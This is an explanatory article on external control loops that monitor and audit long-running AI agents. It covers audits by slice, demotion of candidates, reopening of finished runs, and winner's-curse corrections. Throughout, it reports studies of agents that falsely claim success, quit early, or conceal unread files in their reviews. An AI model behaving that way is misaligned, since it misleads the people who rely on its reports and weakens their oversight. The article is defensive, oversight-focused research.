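# External control loops for long-running AI agents: auditing results and reopening finished runs

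## What is an external control loop, and how does it differ from an agent checking itself?

An external control loop is a process that runs alongside an AI agent, inspects the agent's results during the work, and decides whether the work is finished. An agent here means a language model that repeatedly uses tools, such as a terminal or a browser, to pursue a goal. Such agents can work for hours without a person present. By default, they decide for themselves which results to keep and when to stop, but an external control loop makes both decisions for them.

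Suppose a hydrology group has a model that predicts river flow in forty basins, and leaves an agent overnight to improve it. The group first sets a contract, which states what data the agent may use, how to test results and what must hold before the agent may stop. A run is the agent's one attempt at the task, from start to recorded end. The harness is the software that supplies the language model's tools, context and instructions. The transcript records what the agent wrote, which tools it called and what they returned. The agent rewrites the flow equations, tests each version and puts some forward as improvements, called candidates. The test yields an aggregate score, which is an average over all forty basins, and each basin is a slice of that average. At three in the morning the agent picks the candidate with the highest score, writes a report and stops.

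By then, the winning candidate may have gained its points in thirty easy basins while ruining the forecasts for the three that flood. Or the report may describe a finished, tested model when the test never ran. The second problem is a false success, a claim of completion that the state of the system contradicts. Nobody is awake to catch either problem, so the agent's verdict stands until morning.

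### The cycle of the loop

Srinivasan and Paragiri (2026), in *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, describe a control loop that they tried on the fire component of an ecosystem model. A monitor watches the run. It launches the agent and owns the agent's terminal, so it can send instructions and continue or stop the run.

The cycle starts with the monitor watching the run until the agent reaches a decision point, such as when an evaluation has finished or the agent has gone idle. The monitor then collects evidence, which can be misleading if a results file is only half-written. Srinivasan and Paragiri's monitor takes the end of a computing process as its signal, then waits until the result files exist and have stopped changing.

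The next step is the audit, in which an auditor inspects a candidate or a claim of completion. The auditor may be a program, a person or a model, and is called a judge if it is a language model. In this design, the judge receives a compact summary of the evidence and returns a structured decision on whether the run satisfies the contract, what kind of candidate this is, and whether to intervene. The judge only advises. The monitor writes and delivers any message, so a mistaken judgement does not reach the agent unfiltered.

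After the audit the monitor has four options.

- It stays silent, if the evidence is in order.
- It sends a correction while the agent is still working, for instance an instruction to test the flood-prone basins separately.
- It demotes a candidate, which means withdrawing its accepted status, or refusing that status to the top scorer.
- It reopens the run, making the agent continue after the agent has declared itself finished.

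Then the cycle repeats. The run ends only when the loop records a final status, and the agent's closing report does not count as one.

Other systems divide the options differently. In *MatHarness* (2026), a system for computational materials science, the auditor reads the files and the full record of the agent's actions, then returns one of seven verdicts: continue, validate, replan, reframe, reject, recover or escalate. When necessary, it also recomputes a key conclusion with a different simulation engine, which is a much stronger check than having a second model review the conclusion.

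### Agents that check themselves

An external control loop would be unnecessary if the agent could check its own work, and in 2023 several groups proposed methods that assume it can. In *Self-Refine* (2023), one language model writes a draft, comments on it and revises it using the comments, repeating the last two steps until a stopping condition is met. In Reflexion, which Shinn and colleagues published the same year, the agent writes down what went wrong in a failed attempt and uses the note in the next one. Park and Choi (2026) point out in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* that both methods assume a model can reliably judge its own output.

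In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether models can correct their own reasoning by asking them to review and revise their answers without outside information. Over two rounds, GPT-3.5 fell from 75.9 to 74.7 percent on school mathematics problems and from 75.8 to 41.8 percent on commonsense questions. GPT-4 fell from 95.5 to 89.0 percent on a sample of 200 mathematics problems. Some earlier experiments, including Reflexion's, had reported gains, which Huang and colleagues traced to the experimenters' use of the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. Under that rule, GPT-3.5 rose to 84.3 percent on the mathematics problems. The reported gains therefore depended on an outside party that knew the correct answers and decided when the run ended.

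A critical survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), reached a compatible conclusion: self-correction works in tasks where reliable external feedback is available. Work from 2026 complicates the picture somewhat. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, measured what a second pass does to 29 open-weight models and found that it lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 settings on a reading-comprehension benchmark, but in only 10 of 28 on school mathematics. The arithmetic behind this is simple. If a model answers a share *a* of questions correctly at first, repairs a share *r* of its errors and spoils a share *h* of its correct answers, then its accuracy changes by

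(1 − *a*) × *r* − *a* × *h*.

If a model that is 90 percent accurate reviews its own answers, repairing 15 percent of its errors and spoiling 2 percent of its correct answers, its accuracy falls by 0.3 percentage points. Careless self-review is riskier for more accurate agents because they have fewer errors to repair and more correct answers to spoil.

Self-correction works best on tasks where checking is easy. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) gave models logic puzzles whose solutions can be verified by plugging them in. A second pass removed about two thirds of the errors on average. It turned at most 2.1 percent of all answers from right to wrong, compared with up to 13.25 percent on harder reasoning and expert-knowledge questions. They did not test open-ended work such as long-form writing or coding. Self-correction is therefore a poor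 fit for parts of the overnight run. Checking whether the file exists is as easy as checking a puzzle solution, but checking whether the new flow equations are defensible is harder.

### Who judges, on what evidence, with what authority

The word "external" covers three separate properties of a check: who judges, what evidence the judge sees, and who has authority over the run's status. A check can be external in any one of these respects without the other two.

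A judge's position in the conversation seems to matter more than its identity. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate code patches for correctness and compared the ratings with test results. When the patch appeared in a fresh context, the ratings separated working from broken patches almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99 (the chance that a randomly drawn working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly drawn broken one). The AUROC fell to 0.89 when the model wrote a patch and rated it in the same reply, and to 0.92 when it rated the patch in a later turn of the same conversation. Telling the model "you wrote this" had little effect by itself. The tests were short and simple, so the size of the bias after a long run is unknown.

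*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) found a larger gap with planted errors. Across 14 models without special training for reasoning, models corrected an error placed in their own reply 64.5 percent less often, on average, than the identical error in a user's message. When the models had actually made the errors, presenting them as someone else's led the models to correct only 4 to 11 percent, so most went uncorrected either way. The bias is also not universal. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) tested whether mid-tier models would accept fixes that a program had verified. The models that had written the drafts rejected 15.3 percent of the fixes and outside models rejected 20.4 percent, a difference small enough to be noise.

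Song has run two experiments on whether a fresh session or a different model improves review, both using the same 30 documents and programs with 150 planted errors. In the first, *Cross-Context Review* (2026), a second review in the same session did clearly worse than a review in a fresh one, but the fresh review did not reliably beat a single self-review. In the second, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), a strong reviewer from another developer did not score significantly better than the original model in a fresh session. But the two models caught partly different errors, and one review by each found 56.7 percent of the errors, compared with 42.7 percent for two fresh reviews by the original model. Both papers are single-author preprints, and Song discloses that some of the records are damaged. A fresh session takes little extra effort and is probably worth having. Adding a review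 by another developer's model catches more errors, at least when that model is a strong one.

Even a judge from another company, in a fresh session, can assess only the agent's account of the run if that is all it reads. Park and Choi call such a judge in-band and contrast it with an out-of-band evaluator, which uses its own tools to query databases, version history or usage statistics. More material does not always improve the verdict. The audit agent in *Gym-Anything* (2026), a test environment for agents that operate ordinary software, sees all the screenshots of a run but not the agent's chain of thought, because its builders found that the reasoning biased the verdict.

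Authority means the power to change what the system records about the run. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026), the harness prompts a review after certain events, such as a tool failure, or after ten tool calls or five minutes of execution. The agent then carries out the review and records the findings itself, so it controls the verdict but not the trigger. In the experiments in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026), a controller copies the agent's code changes into a clean environment after every action and runs hidden tests. The first state that passes sets the completion time, and nothing the agent later declares can change it. The controller therefore has full authority over the record, but it doesn't steer the work because the agent never receives the test output.

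Four common arrangements compare as follows.

| Arrangement | Who judges | What the judge sees | Who decides that the run is over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-critique | The agent, usually in its own session | Its own transcript | The agent |
| Second model reading the transcript | Another model, or the same one in a fresh session | What the agent wrote and did | The agent, unless someone connects the verdict to the run |
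| Completion check inside the harness | A script or a model, when the agent ends a turn | Usually the session; a script can also run tests | The harness, as long as the session lasts |
| Separate process that owns the run | A program, model or person outside the session | Whatever the operator connects: files, slices, live systems | The process, which records the final status |

Srinivasan and Paragiri's own loop belongs in the bottom row, although its judge is only modestly independent because it runs on the same model as the agent it judges. The loop's strengths are its per-slice evidence and the monitor's control over the run.

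### Could a better prompt do the same?

Srinivasan and Paragiri argue that writing the audit into the agent's instructions (test every basin, keep no candidate that damages one, do not stop early) cannot replace the external loop, for two reasons. First, the agent receives its prompt at the start of the run. The prompt cannot restart the agent when an evaluation finishes, and once the agent has stopped, it has no turn left in which to act. Second, the agent is optimising the same score that may be misleading, so its assessment of its own candidate shares the score's bias.

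The second reason is weaker than it looks. An outside judge who reads only the average over forty basins will pick the same bad candidate as the agent, and Srinivasan and Paragiri concede that this is true of any external check that relies on the same number. The shared bias is therefore mainly an argument for better evidence, which a prompt can at least demand. Srinivasan and Paragiri's prompt already required region-by-region checks, but an agent working under it decided for itself whether it had followed that instruction, and it still damaged some regions.

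A more practical objection to the first reason is that modern harnesses do supply another turn. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets users attach hooks, which are small programs that the harness calls at set moments. Anthropic lists the end of the agent's turn as one of these moments, and the hook can then inspect what happened and return a decision. According to Anthropic's *hooks guide*, the hook can also consult a model. Each time the agent tries to stop, a user's hook could have a model check whether all forty basins have passed.

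The hook shows that something can act after the agent stops, but a second check alone does not make an external control loop. If the hook passes a second model's comments to the agent, and the agent can disagree and finish anyway, the agent still decides whether the run is finished. If the hook can refuse the stop, it has authority over the agent, but only within its own session. If it asks an outside process for the verdict, and only that process can mark the run as finished, the hook delivers the decisions of an external control loop. Whether the agent or an outside process sets the final status matters more than where the code sits. Park and Choi set a similar rule for their own architecture, in which the agent may review its work but has no authority to close a cycle.

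### Approving actions and grading steps

Two other practices also use a judge to oversee an agent, and one of them is approving single actions before they execute. In *ReplayRCA* (2026), a supervising model receives the task, the steps so far and one pending action that can't be undone. It may allow the action or replace it, and it may intervene only once per run. The external control loop examines results and claims of completion, mostly after the fact, so it can't help once an agent has deleted a database, because demotion doesn't restore the data. But a check on single actions would have passed everything the hydrology agent did, because editing an equation, running a test and writing a report are each harmless.

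The other practice is process supervision, which gives a model feedback during training on each intermediate step and not just on its final answer. Lightman and colleagues applied it to mathematical reasoning in 2023. The feedback changes the model's weights, which affects its behaviour on every later task. A control loop acts on one run and leaves the weights unchanged. An agent that the loop reopens today is just as likely to stop early tomorrow, unless it reads something in its files that changes its behaviour. Park and Choi's evaluator therefore leaves a written rejection, which the agent must read in the next cycle before doing anything else.

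## How often do agents stop too early or report success that is not there?

A run can end badly in several ways, and the loop should respond differently to each. In the overnight run on forty river basins, the agent stops early if it recalibrates twelve basins, lists the other twenty-eight as "next steps" and ends the run with five hours left. It reports a false success if it writes that all forty basins passed the test when the test never ran on nine of them. It fails honestly if it reports that the gauge data for three basins are corrupt and that it could not improve those forecasts.

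These categories can overlap, because an agent that stops early may also claim to have finished. A loop can respond to an early stop by telling the agent to continue, but it has to detect a false success before it can respond. More hours may achieve nothing after an honest failure, since the gauge data will still be corrupt.

Published rates run from 3 percent to over 90 percent. Much of that spread comes from what researchers count and what they divide by.

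### False success in customer service

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) uses 9,876 runs from the public leaderboard of tau2-bench, by eight model families including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. In this benchmark, a simulated customer asks an agent to change a flight, refund an order or fix a device, and a program then compares the final state of the system with the correct one.

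| Tasks | Runs | Failed runs | False success (share of failures) | Honest failure (share of failures) | Unclear (share of failures) | False success (share of all runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% | about 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% | about 10% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% | 0.4% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 44% | 21% | about 6% |

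There were 616 false successes in total. The last column is closer to what an operator would see, because nobody knows in advance which runs have failed. If every successful run also ended with a claim of success, about 7 percent of all success claims were false.

Advani labelled the failed runs by searching their closing messages for set phrases. A message counted as a false success if it contained a phrase such as "successfully" or "has been processed" and none such as "I cannot" or "transferring you to a human". The reverse counted as an honest failure, and messages with both kinds of phrase or neither went into the unclear group. A person then classified 200 runs from outside the unclear group without seeing their labels, and agreed with 91.5 percent of the labels. The phrase search does not check specific claims against the database, so some of the 616 cases may be wrong actions that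 the agent reported truthfully. For example, an agent that issues a refund it should have refused leaves the database in the wrong state, and a truthful report of that refund would still match the phrases for false success.

False success is rare in the telecom tasks, possibly because the simulated customer can check the state independently. Advani treats this only as a hypothesis, because telecom is the only such domain, has just 15 false successes, and differs from the others in other ways too. The unclear cases do not explain the gap, since counting all of them as false successes would raise the telecom share to only 21 percent, less than half the share in airline or retail tasks.

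The share of failures that were false successes also varied widely by model. It was 13 percent for GPT-5.2 and 79 percent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview, which tended to reason that an action should have worked without checking whether it had.

Advani's second set of runs, now mainly of historical interest, comes from AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps. The agents were built on GPT-4o, GPT-4-Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder. In the 1,879 failed runs where the agent explicitly reported a status, it claimed success 75.8 percent of the time. The labels are cleaner than those for tau2-bench because the agents wrote "success" or "fail" into a database field, so nobody had to interpret their wording.

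### Why judges miss false success

One defence is to have a model judge read the transcript and decide whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3-70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini as judges on the customer-service runs. The measure was again AUROC, this time for how well each judge told false successes from genuine ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

No judge scored above 0.65 with any of five prompts, which included a checklist and a turn-by-turn review. Advani also gave three of the judges the benchmark's own specification of the task, including the expected actions, but the best of them scored only 0.63. A simple classifier that weighs the frequency of words and word pairs scored about 0.83 on tasks it had not been trained on. If a person reviewed the tenth of runs that each method rated most suspicious, they would see 72 percent of the false successes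 with the classifier and 13 percent with the best judge. Half of the runs the classifier flagged would be false alarms.

Advani argues that judges mistake confident closing language for evidence of completion. All five judges tended to rate honest failures, in which the agent admitted a problem, as more clearly failed than false successes, although the agent had not completed the task in either case.

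Wording can't be the whole explanation, however. Deleting the closing message raised Sonnet 4.5's score only from 0.58 to 0.64, and DeepSeek-R1 did slightly worse without it. With all the agent's prose removed, the best judge scored 0.605. The judges apparently also struggled to tell from the tool outputs whether the right thing had happened.

The comparison favors the classifier, which learned from thousands of labelled runs, while the judges were given no examples. When Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail tasks, or the reverse, its average score fell to 0.70 at best, not far above the best judge. The judges are also old models by now, and none could query the database. The 0.65 ceiling applies only to these models reading transcripts, and newer judges may well do better.

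### Stopping early on tasks that last hours

Customer-service conversations are short. For longer work, Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, gave 17 models 46 command-line tasks, such as repairing a climate-data pipeline or reproducing a published experiment, with 90 minutes for each. A program grades every part of a task from 0 to 1 and combines the grades into a partial reward,

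*R* = (*w*₁*r*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*r*ₖ) / (*w*₁ + … + *w*ₖ),

where each *r* is the grade for one part and each *w* is its weight. The weights are normally equal. An agent that completes four of five equally weighted parts and half of the fifth receives 0.9, and a task counts as solved from 0.95.

Of 660 unsolved runs, 79 percent ended because time ran out. Agents ended another 124, or 19 percent, before the time was up. Li and colleagues call 14 of these false finishes because the agent quit with most of the work done, at a reward of at least 0.75. For example, Kimi K2.7 Code stopped at a reward of 0.92 on a task to speed up a database's queries.

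Those 14 cases are weak evidence about agents in general, because half of them come from one legal task. Seven models stopped that task with rewards between 0.80 and 0.87 and roughly 20 minutes left. The task has 70 stages of questions, and an agent that has submitted its last answer may see nothing more to do. The other 110 early exits were further from completion, and Kimi K2.6's runs among them had an average reward of 0.11. Reopening every early exit could have solved at most a fifth of the unsolved runs, because in most of the others the agent was still working when its time ran out.

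*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), the October 2026 update, expanded the benchmark to 77 tasks, doubled the time limit to three hours and tested 15 models. Its harness now works as a small external control loop that checks each claim of completion and resumes the run if the check fails. An agent can no longer end an unsolved run by declaring it finished, so the new version has no figure comparable to the earlier 124.

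Agents in the test often claimed to have finished tasks they had not solved. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two strongest models, first claimed completion after a median of 7 and 8 minutes, respectively. On tasks they never solved, they claimed completion 24 and 17 times on average, and MiniMax M3 did so 58 times. Hunyuan hy4, GLM-5.3, Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro often worked for one and a half to two and a half hours before their first claim.

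Across all models, 92 percent of completion claims came from runs that never passed. The share of agents' final reports that are false could be lower, because a single failed run can contribute dozens of claims. For example, if five runs passed on their first claim and another five never passed but claimed completion twelve times each, 92 percent of claims would come from failed runs, although only half of the runs failed. In ordinary use, a run would end at its first claim, and Li and colleagues do not report how many first claims were false.

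Much of the progress came late. GPT-6 Astra's median solution took 24 minutes, about three times as long as its median first claim. In 693 runs with checkpoints, the mean reward rose from 0.29 after half an hour to 0.43 at the end, and 60 runs crossed the pass mark in between. A harness that accepted the first claim would probably have lost some of these solutions. But 65 runs finished with a clearly lower reward than at an earlier checkpoint, mostly in games and puzzles where later moves damaged earlier progress, so a loop that keeps an agent working should save its earlier results.

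### What current agents leave out of their reports

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured false reports more directly. They asked agents to review a set of files, such as for a security audit or before a software release, and to state how they had scoped the review. The twelve models included Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6, and the proprietary ones ran in their developers' command-line tools. The files always fitted in the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. A program then checked the transcript and counted a file as read if even one line unique to that file had reached the agent.

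By this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9 percent). The agent explicitly claimed to have read everything in 409 of those incomplete reviews, didn't mention the gap in 213, and admitted it in the other 152. The first two groups, counted as misleading, made up 80.4 percent of the incomplete reviews. That rate ranged from 59 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna.

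Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58 percent of the defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files, compared with 32 percent for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed 77 percent, but their users knew the review was incomplete. Requiring agents to delegate to subagents increased the number of files read, but agents still concealed the gap in 83 to 100 percent of the reviews that stayed incomplete, depending on the model.

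These rates apply to demanding reviews. Smyth and colleagues built only five scenarios, refined them mainly on Claude Opus, and made the file collections large because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. Their method does avoid the weakness of Advani's judges. The model that classified the final reports received a list, generated by a program, of the files the agent had and had not read, so it did not have to infer this from the agent's own account.

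### Proposed causes

Training may reward models for appearing to finish a task. Smyth and colleagues suggest that a grader who sees only a report may prefer one that claims full coverage to one that discloses a gap. Alternatively, training tasks may have been so easy that models always did what they reported, in which case training never separated finishing from claiming to finish. Smyth and colleagues tested neither idea. They note that OpenAI blamed false claims by its older model o3 on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful, and that it responded by rewarding honest admissions on impossible tasks. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6 percent of their incomplete reviews.

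Another possible cause is weak checking, which Li and colleagues favour as the explanation for the false finishes in the first version of their benchmark. Once the visible errors are gone, an agent has to search for defects that nothing points to, and many agents stop before doing so. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) reports tests of agents that navigate simulated spaces, some of which reported success without having made any progress. It suggests that these agents may have misjudged the situation or may use the report as a default way to exit. In the same tests, the model InternVL3.5-38B showed the opposite problem, reaching the goal in 399 episodes but failing to report it in 201 of them.

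A more specific cause of early stopping is a nearly full context window. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up tasks prematurely as it neared this limit, a behaviour often called "context anxiety". Summarising the earlier conversation so that the same agent could continue was not enough to stop it, so Anthropic had the harness clear the window and start a new agent with a written handover. When Anthropic ran the same harness with Claude Opus 4.5, released about two months after Sonnet 4.5, the behaviour was gone and the resets were no longer needed. Anthropic does not report how often either model stopped early.

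*Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) measured similar behaviour on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle whose shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves for *n* disks. All the puzzles fitted within the models' limits, yet models often gave up on the grounds that the solution would be too long. This accounted for 73.4 percent of failures by Claude Sonnet 3.7, but only 10.7 percent of those by Sonnet 4.5 and 5.1 percent of those by Gemini 2.5 Flash. Models whose responses raised this concern overestimated the length of their output by about 24 percent, while the others underestimated it by 19 percent. Igbinedion and colleagues see the overestimate as a cause of giving up, but they asked for the estimates only after the models had finished, so it is uncertain which caused which.

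Newer models may still have a milder form of the habit. *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (2026) examines models that decide when to summarise and shorten their context. Without an instruction to wait, a Claude Opus model first did so with a median of 16 percent of its 128,000-token budget in use, and Kimi did so at 29 percent. Shortening the context early does not end the task, but it can discard information that the agent needs later.

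### How far older rates still apply

Anthropic's experience shows that a specific tendency to stop early can disappear within one model release. A rate of early stopping measured on Sonnet 4.5 would have been a poor reason to build resets for Opus 4.5. Advani's percentages also describe models that their developers have since replaced, so they should not be used to predict how current models will behave. False claims of completion have been more persistent. They appear in the AppWorld agents, in Advani's customer-service runs and in the file reviews by models from 2026, but the tasks and definitions differ too much to establish a trend.

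An operator therefore needs to measure the rate for the current model on the actual task, and measure it again after each change of model. An accurate estimate takes more runs than one might expect. If the hydrology group checks thirty finished runs against the actual files and finds three false successes, its estimate is 10 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval is about 2 to 27 percent.

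## How does an audit find that an accepted result should be demoted?

An audit looks at a candidate's results slice by slice, because ranking by the average can put the wrong candidate first. Suppose two candidates change the forecast scores in ten equally weighted river basins as follows (the numbers are invented).

| Candidate | Change in each of eight basins | Change in each of the other two | Mean change |
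|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.025 | −0.090 | +0.0020 |
| B | +0.002 | −0.004 | +0.0008 |

Candidate A's gains add up to 0.200 and its losses to 0.180. The net gain of 0.020 across ten basins averages 0.002 per basin, more than twice B's mean gain. An agent that keeps the candidate with the highest average therefore keeps A, although A makes forecasts much worse in two basins and B barely changes them in any. Each basin counts for a tenth of the average, so a loss of 0.09 in one basin lowers the average by only 0.009, and modest gains elsewhere can offset it.

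*Recommendations on test datasets for evaluating AI solutions in pathology* (2022) warns that systems with high average accuracy often do much worse on certain kinds of image, with gaps that can exceed 20 percent. Researchers in medical AI call this problem hidden stratification. Rare subgroups are especially at risk because larger ones dominate the average.

Srinivasan and Paragiri call it an inversion when one candidate has the better average but the other is the defensible choice. They expect inversions to be common in automated research because a change can easily help the easy parts of a problem while harming the hard ones. Near a strong baseline, the candidates' averages also often differ by no more than the test's noise, even when their results in single regions are far apart.

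### Two candidates for a fire model

Srinivasan and Paragiri's demonstration uses the fire component of the Ecosystem Demography model, which simulates vegetation on land. The component predicts how much area burns, and the agent had to find a better formula for predicting this worldwide. The contract allowed a fixed set of inputs that the model produces, such as dryness, rainfall, temperature and vegetation productivity. It prohibited rules for named regions, direct use of latitude or longitude, outside data, lookup tables for each location and fitting the target directly. Without these prohibitions, the agent could have raised its score by memorising the right answer for each place.

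The task is designed in a way that makes an inversion likely. The baseline predicts too much fire in several regions that rarely burn, so the obvious fix is a term that lowers the predictions. But that term can also lower them in boreal forest, which does burn. The study therefore shows that an inversion can happen on a task prone to it, but does not measure how often one happens on other tasks.

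Srinivasan and Paragiri compared three conditions:

- a demanding prompt, which required the agent to reproduce the baseline, check its results globally and by region, propose a single legal formula and keep logs
- the same prompt with an added paragraph asking the agent to draw on mechanisms from other fields
- the control loop wrapped around the agent's run

The agent was Hermes, an open-source agent from Nous Research, running on GPT-5.5. It never saw the groupings of regions used in the analysis, so it could not tune its formula to them.

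The clearest run took place under the loop. In it, the agent produced two serious candidates from the same family of formulas, one tuned more aggressively than the other.

| Candidate | Global score | Change in boreal score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| More aggressive | 0.6774 | −0.086 | Demote |
| Gentler | 0.6767 | −0.004 | Accept |

The boreal figures appear to average two regions. The aggressive candidate lost about 0.10 in one and 0.07 in the other, while the gentler one stayed within about 0.006 and 0.003 of the baseline. The judge rejected the aggressive candidate because of these losses, and the run accepted the gentler one.

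The average could not separate the two candidates, because the gap of 0.0007 is within the noise by Srinivasan and Paragiri's own account. That is weaker than their claim that the average favors the wrong candidate. An agent that treated the two as tied would have needed another basis for choosing, and the regional results provide one. To show that an average can clearly favor the wrong candidate, the study would need a pair whose gap exceeds the noise.

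The aggressive candidate may also have had advantages. Srinivasan and Paragiri describe the global score as a mean over all regions, so a candidate that lost heavily in boreal forest but still scored slightly higher overall must have done better in other regions. They report that the gentler candidate kept "comparable repairs elsewhere" but do not give the gains by region.

Neither prompt was enough by itself. Under the demanding prompt, the damage occurred in the boreal regions. The extra paragraph led the agent to combine several mechanisms earlier in the run but did not improve its best results.

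### What the audit asks for

For each serious candidate, the agent's run must produce a structured account with six items. Applied to the river model, they would be:

- where the candidate helps, for instance in the rain-fed basins
- where it harms, for instance in the snow-fed ones
- which basins stay unchanged
- how each component of the test moves, such as the timing and the height of flood peaks
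- a condition that separates the helped basins from the harmed ones, built only from inputs that the contract allows
- a small, bounded experiment that tests whether this condition really separates them

The agent can use the last two items to turn a complaint into a direction for its search. If the new equation fails wherever snow is on the ground, temperature may separate the basins where it fails from those where it works, and the agent can test a version that applies the equation only above freezing. It is not allowed to just list the snow-fed basins by name.

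Sometimes no such condition exists. In the fire task, the permitted inputs can identify a dry season in which vegetation burns, but they omit human ignition, lightning, wind and the structure of the vegetation. Srinivasan and Paragiri suggest that these omissions may be why a blunt reduction in predicted fire can't succeed everywhere. In such cases, the account records which separations the agent tried and why each failed, which helps the next researcher more than a score that stopped improving.

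The audit then assigns the candidate one of five roles.

| Role | Meaning | Invented example from the river model |
|---|---|---|
| Score winner | Has the best average but fails the test by slices | Best average, much worse in three flood-prone basins |
| Defended candidate | Holds up on the average and by slices | Small average gain, no basin clearly worse |
| Tradeoff | Repairs one part and damages another | Better in dry basins, worse in snow-fed ones |
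| Informative failure | Rules out a direction | Shows that changing soil depth cannot correct flood timing |
| Rejected shortcut | Gains its score by a route that the audit does not allow | A hidden table of corrections for each basin |

Across the runs that Srinivasan and Paragiri examined, almost every serious candidate had a global score within noise of the baseline, and the audit sorted these candidates into the first four roles. The roles can overlap. The aggressive fire formula was a score winner, but it could equally count as a tradeoff because it improved results in low-fire regions and worsened them in boreal ones. A loop that treats the two roles differently would need a rule for such cases.

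### How much weight the fire study can bear

The evidence for demotion comes mainly from one cleanly certified run, meaning the loop recorded a proper final status. Other runs showed similar patterns, but some ended without certification, and Srinivasan and Paragiri leave open how often the loop changes an outcome. They did not test which of the two candidates the agent would have submitted on its own. The boreal damage under the prompt alone makes it plausible that the agent would have chosen the wrong one, but one of the study's strongest candidates also came from a run without the loop.

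The judge uses the same model as the agent. This matters little for the demotion itself, because a program could have compared a regional loss of 0.086 with a threshold. It matters more for items that need scientific judgement, such as whether a proposed separating condition makes physical sense, because the judge and the agent may share blind spots there. It is also unclear from the design whether the judge did better because it was outside the run or because it received a compact summary of the regional evidence.

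Choosing which slices to protect is a value judgement that an audit cannot derive from the scores. There is a scientific reason to protect the boreal slice, since a formula that predicts little fire in a forest that burns probably has the wrong mechanism. The choice is harder for the ten river basins, because choosing B over A protects two of them but gives up nearly all the improvement in the other eight, whose residents might reasonably prefer A. The hydrology group should settle such questions in the contract, before anyone knows which candidate the answer will favour.

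### Luck in the winning score

Srinivasan and Paragiri say that the boreal loss is well above that region's noise, but they do not report the size of the noise. An auditor needs that number, partly because choosing the best of many noisy scores overstates how good the winner is.

Suppose an agent tests 100 equally good candidates, and each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.004. The highest score will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations, or 0.010, above the winner's true score. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives the corresponding values as 1.03 standard deviations for 4 candidates and 1.77 for 16.

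If the candidates really do differ, part of the winner's lead is real. In Hu and Tang's model, the real share is

*s*² / (*s*² + *e*²),

where *s* is the standard deviation of the candidates' true effects and *e* that of the errors that differ between them. With *s* = 0.003 and *e* = 0.004, the share is 0.36. The best of 100 would then lead the average candidate by about 0.0125 on the test, of which only 0.0045 is real. Similar candidates tend to make the same mistakes on the same test items, which makes *e* smaller than the full noise of a score.

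Hu and Tang tested small Qwen models that rewrote their own instructions for classification and mathematics tasks. In each round the model wrote four new versions, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current version. When the loop reused the same 16 test items in every round, the final score on those items was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on 600 unseen items. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. These loops edited short instructions, so the figures may not apply to agents that write code for hours.

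A candidate with an inflated score can still be the best choice. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomised experiments, separates error in the winner's estimate from choosing an inferior option. If a retest reduces a candidate's gain from 0.010 to 0.004, the hydrology group should correct its report. It should demote the candidate only if another one now does better or the gain has disappeared. Distrusting every top scorer isn't a good policy either. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), agents proposed at least five variants of rules that override near-ties or promote the second-best candidate, and none beat the existing rule.

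### Retesting on fresh data

The most direct way to correct for a lucky score is to test again on data that played no part in the selection. Hu and Tang scored the starting version and the current version on 64 fresh items each. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number their smallest loops used on candidates. After the retest, the reported gain was no longer too high on average, and its typical error was 5.7 points, down from 15.5. The loops' gains were usually about that size themselves, so confirming an improvement of a few points would take several hundred items.

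For agents whose results vary with the random seed, *AutoScientists* (2026) describes a rule that takes less compute. The system estimates how much the score varies when the same program is run again. It accepts gains of more than two standard deviations without a rerun and retests smaller ones with a second seed. This protects against a lucky run, but a candidate that suits the particular test data will pass both times.

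Test data are no longer fresh once their results influence the agent. *SoL-Pi* (2026), a system that searches for more efficient agent harnesses, therefore freezes a candidate before the final evaluation and never returns the results to the search. Even an accept-or-reject verdict gives the agent some information. A loop that tests eight candidates in each of ten rounds and accepts two, in different rounds, could produce any of 2,880 decision histories, and the agent's next proposals can depend on which one occurred.

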